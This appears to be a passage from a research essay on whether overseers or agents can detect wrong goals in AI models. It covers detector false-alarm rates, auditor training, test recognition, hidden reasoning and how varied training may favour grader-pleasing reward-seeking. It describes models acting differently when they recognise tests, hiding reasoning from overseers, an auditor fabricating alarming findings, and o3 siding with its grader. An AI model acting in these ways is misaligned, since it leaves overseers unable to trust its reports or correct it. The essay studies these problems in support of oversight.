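Distinguishing situations may be rare, in which case even a detector with a low false alarm rate could be wrong most of the times it raises an alarm. Suppose that 1 situation in 10,000 is distinguishing, and that a detector catches 95% of these and raises a false alarm in 1% of the rest. In a million situations it will give 95 true alarms and 9,999 false ones, so fewer than 1% of its alarms will be right. Checking them all at a minute each would take a person 168 hours, and someone who has just dismissed a hundred false alarms may well dismiss the next true one.

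For half of the alarms to be true, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 1 in 10,500. Showing a rate that low would take about 31,500 harmless situations with no false alarms, which is feasible because harmless situations are easy to collect. A second check on every alarm would also help. If it had the same error rates as the first and made its mistakes independently, it would leave about 90 true alarms and 100 false ones. However, detectors built in similar ways tend to make the same mistakes.

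Low precision is already a problem in practice. Zhang (2026) reports in *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors* that language models auditing for a planted behaviour had a precision of 4.5%, so about 21 of every 22 alarms were false. Published error rates can also be too optimistic. Cooney and colleagues re-examined an earlier lie detector that had reportedly caught at least 96% of lies with a false-alarm rate of 1%. After they corrected a mistake in how its threshold was set, it caught 73.2%.

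Alarms are more likely to be correct when an overseer audits whole models instead of single situations, because wrong goals may be much more common among models than distinguishing situations are in daily use. If one model in ten had a wrong goal, and the detector had the same error rates (5% misses and 1% false alarms), about 91% of its alarms would be correct.

Designers can also train auditors to avoid false alarms, but only with a suitable reward. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) first rewarded an auditor for how concerning its findings were, and then for finding a behaviour they had planted. The auditor learned to manufacture alarming findings or to announce conclusions it had not established. They had more success when a judge compared two investigations of the same model and half of the training cases had nothing planted in them. The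 auditor, a version of Claude Haiku 4.5, then scored 99.6 for avoiding false positives and 72.7 for audit quality, compared with 68.0 for audit quality from the larger Opus 4.6. It had learned to run controlled experiments, varying the scenario and comparing the answers, instead of pressing models to confess.

### Reasons to expect improvement

Language models have far more information about possible goals than the CoinRun agent did. Self-prediction also seems to improve with size, at least among the Qwen models that learned the preferences of invented characters.

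The closest evidence to a scaling curve comes from Cooney and colleagues, who tested four lie detectors on 31 models with between 2 billion and 1 trillion parameters, using prompts that told the models to lie. All four worked better on more capable models, with rank correlations between capability and performance of 0.41 to 0.71. But most of these detectors did much worse on models trained to lie, so steady improvement on prompted lies can leave the harder problem of detecting trained lies unsolved. Misgeneralized goals also come from training, so the results on trained lies are probably the better guide.

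Cooney and colleagues distinguish two hopes for such tools. The weaker is that a detector provides one useful clue among many, which requires only moderate accuracy. The stronger, which they consider well out of reach for current methods, is that it supports a claim such as "this model does not believe it has goal G, with probability at least 95%".

Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, is more optimistic about reading a model's internal activity than about judging its behaviour. People may become unable to tell whether a very capable model's actions are good, but *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* argues that there is no similar fundamental reason for oversight based on the model's internals to get harder with scale. One reader replied that models appear to be getting better at manipulating their own thoughts, and warned that if developers train on what they find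 inside a model, the model may learn to hide it. The risk is lower if developers use these methods only for final audits.

### Test recognition and hidden reasoning

Newer models often recognise that they are being tested, as developers' own safety reports from late 2026 acknowledge. This can produce an improving scaling curve even when nothing has improved. Suppose a model misses 20% of goal conflicts in real use, but always asks when it recognises a test. If it recognises a share r of the tests, its measured miss rate is

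measured miss rate = (1 − r) × 20%

Suppose three successive models each miss 20% of ambiguities in real use but none in tests they recognise. If they recognise none, half and 95% of their tests, respectively, their test miss rates will be 20%, 10% and 1%, with no improvement in real use.

Testers could report results separately for episodes in which the model showed no sign of suspecting a test. But a model may recognise a test without mentioning it in its written reasoning, which is becoming less informative. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. Earlier that year, *Loss of Oversight*, by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, drew on 25 expert interviews to assess how capability gains might make it harder to audit models, monitor them in use and investigate incidents.

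Losing visible reasoning would directly hurt detection, because the only lie detector that still worked on models trained to lie had to read their reasoning. More realistic tests may make it harder for models to recognize that they are being tested, and auditors can learn to write such tests. Rosu and Wang's auditor raised its realism score from 4.6 to 14.0 without any direct reward for realism, though Opus 4.6 scored only slightly lower, at 13.1.

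### Doing what people want and pleasing the grader

Perhaps the hardest ambiguity to detect is between doing what people want and pleasing the grader. If the grader never makes a mistake, the two goals earn the same reward in every training situation. Moving the coin in some levels could resolve the ambiguity in CoinRun. Adding new situations doesn't resolve this one, because a grader has to score them too, so "please the grader" will fit the new rewards as well as the old ones.

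Several recent theories try to predict which of these goals a model will learn. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, use the Price equation from evolutionary biology to describe how reinforcement learning spreads traits that the reward does not target. In the simplest case, each round of training makes a type of attempt more common in proportion to the reward it earns. Let s be the share of attempts in which the model reasons about its grader, r₁ the average reward of those attempts, r₀ the average reward of the others and r̄ the average of all of them. Then

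change in s = s(1 − s)(r₁ − r₀) / r̄

If the goals earn the same reward, the share of attempts that consider the grader (s) does not change. But suppose the grader overrates some answers, and attempts that consider the grader earn 0.62 while the others earn 0.60. If those rewards stayed constant, s would grow from 10% to about 75% after 100 rounds. Real training is less simple, but Soubki and colleagues' estimates closely matched measured changes in language models.

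In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), van der Weij and colleagues present trait selection decomposition, a related framework that measures the separate training pressures that make a trait more or less common. They checked it on several models and training setups. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward.

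*Physics of RL*, an earlier toy model, illustrates how this could happen. It assumes that in each attempt an AI either reasons about the grader or relies on habits specific to the task. In a single environment, reasoning about the grader comes to dominate if it earns more reward at the start and the habits improve slowly, or if it improves much faster than the habits do. With more environments, an AI that reasons about the grader in one becomes more likely to do so in the others, and its skill may carry over too. Habits that are useful in only one environment don't benefit from training in the others.

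Under these assumptions, grader-focused reasoning can start out very rare and still take over if training is varied enough. Each tenfold drop in its starting frequency multiplies the number of environments required by roughly the same factor. If that factor were two, for example, reasoning that started out a thousand times rarer would need eight times as many environments.

The toy model simplifies by assuming that getting better at a task by habit never makes grader-focused reasoning more effective, and by sorting every attempt into one of two types. One commenter noted that arithmetic also carries over between environments without being a form of reward-seeking. Another argued that if reasoning about the grader mostly depends on task skills, training may not favour the extra effort. *Physics of RL* proposes testing the idea on small language models, where researchers can set the advantage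 of grader-focused reasoning, vary the number of environments, and see whether that reasoning takes over when predicted.

If the prediction is right, varied training removes most narrow proxies but does little to resolve this ambiguity. Suppose each new environment has a 10% chance of penalising any given narrow proxy, such as "go right" or "choose option A". After 50 environments, only about 0.5% of those proxies will remain, but "please the grader" will not have been penalised at all. A detector would then have fewer wrong goals to look for, but "please the grader", the hardest to find, would still be among them.

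Even if the prediction is right, varied training need not produce a model that cares only about its grader. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes seeking reward as one of a family of motivations that fit training as well as possible, and notes that good motivations can fit almost as well. Inoculation prompting may help. Designers tell the model during training that an exploit is allowed, so that using it does not conflict with good intentions. A model's state before reinforcement learning matters too. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* describes "rich-get-richer" effects, which could favour good intentions if earlier training had made them common.

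By the same logic, training could favour a habit of asking if asking earned reward in enough environments. OpenAI trained a model on realistic conversations that tested traits such as honesty, epistemic humility and openness to correction, in fields from health to law, and found evidence that the benefits extended beyond the training situations. This is encouraging for those who want agents to learn when to ask, but a grader also scored these conversations, so a model that aimed only to appear humble to the grader would have earned similar rewards to one that aimed to be humble.

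Evidence from real models is mixed. Højmark and colleagues found that o3 sided more with its grader as training went on. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the test on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. This kind of training therefore doesn't always produce reward-seeking. Olmo's training may have been too short or too uniform to produce it, but the comparison can't distinguish those explanations from others. A more direct test would be to train copies of one model on 10, 100 and 1,000 environments, using the same amount of computing power for each copy, and then measure how strongly each sides with its grader.

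### Which results should change minds

Results from toy environments are the weakest evidence about more capable systems, though they are the easiest to interpret because researchers know every goal involved. Brown and Young, for instance, ran 100 episodes for each agent and each pair of objects, including objects with a colour and shapes absent from training. Success in a maze counts only against the broadest objection, that no signal could ever work. Failure is more informative about the method that failed. If an ensemble can't catch a misplaced coin, its supporters need to explain why it would catch something subtler.

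Planted goals are better evidence because they allow tests on large language models. Rosu and Wang trained their auditor on models whose hidden behaviours came from written instructions, and it also worked on models that had acquired such behaviours through training. But failure on planted goals is stronger evidence against overseer-side detectors than success is for them, because short, targeted training probably leaves a goal in an unusually readable form. Neither result affects the claim that an agent cannot flag its own wrong goal, unless the agent itself raised the alarm.

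A detector would be more convincing if it found a goal that nobody had planted and other evidence later confirmed the finding. The researchers would have to fix the detector in advance and record every prediction, including those for models it cleared. Suppose it flagged 10 of 50 models, and later tests found a wrong goal in 8 of those 10 and in 1 of the 40 it had cleared. Catching 8 of 9 wrong goals would be impressive, but with so few cases the true miss rate could still be as high as 48%.

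How the wrong goals were discovered would determine who had to reconsider their view. If ordinary agents asked for help in the right situations before anyone else suspected a problem, that would be the strongest evidence yet against the objection. If only outside overseers found the wrong goals, the objection would stand but matter less in practice. If incidents kept revealing wrong goals in models that a detector had cleared, they would cast doubt on the detector's method.

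Scaling curves can give some evidence about models that don't exist yet. Researchers would train several sizes of model in the same way, fix the share of situations in which each may ask, and plot the miss rate on new kinds of ambiguity against model size. They would need about 430 distinguishing situations per model to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between miss rates of 5% and 10% at the usual 5% significance level. The caveat about counting kinds of ambiguity instead of trials applies here too.

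One objection to training agents to ask about ambiguous goals is that a learned rule for asking can be wrong in the same way as a learned goal. This objection would be much weaker if, among agents trained this way, the more capable ones failed less often to ask when a goal was ambiguous. A failure rate that rose with capability would count against the training. The case for using models trained to disagree would be weaker if more capable models were more likely to all make the same mistake. Any of these trends could change in systems more capable than those studied. For example, if the largest model in the study can't recognise a test, the results may not apply to a successor that can.

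The strongest evidence would be a proof whose assumptions engineers can check in the system they plan to deploy. Existing theorems about asking for help rely on assumptions that are hard to check, such as that the agent can measure how similar two situations are. The guarantee for agents trained on their worst levels comes closer. It mainly assumes that the adversary searches well for those levels and that the available levels cover the situations the agent will meet in deployment. Engineers can use a simulator to estimate how well the adversary searches, but it is much harder to establish that the levels cover deployment.

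A proof of this kind for an ordinary trained policy would refute the objection for the systems it covered. Someone might instead prove that, under conditions that hold in real training, a network retains no usable information about the goals it did not learn. This would rule out alarms based on the agent's confidence or activations, and an agent that has learned to ask for clarification would have little basis for recognizing new kinds of ambiguity. It would affect explicit reward posteriors and models trained to disagree less, since both keep alternative goals by design.
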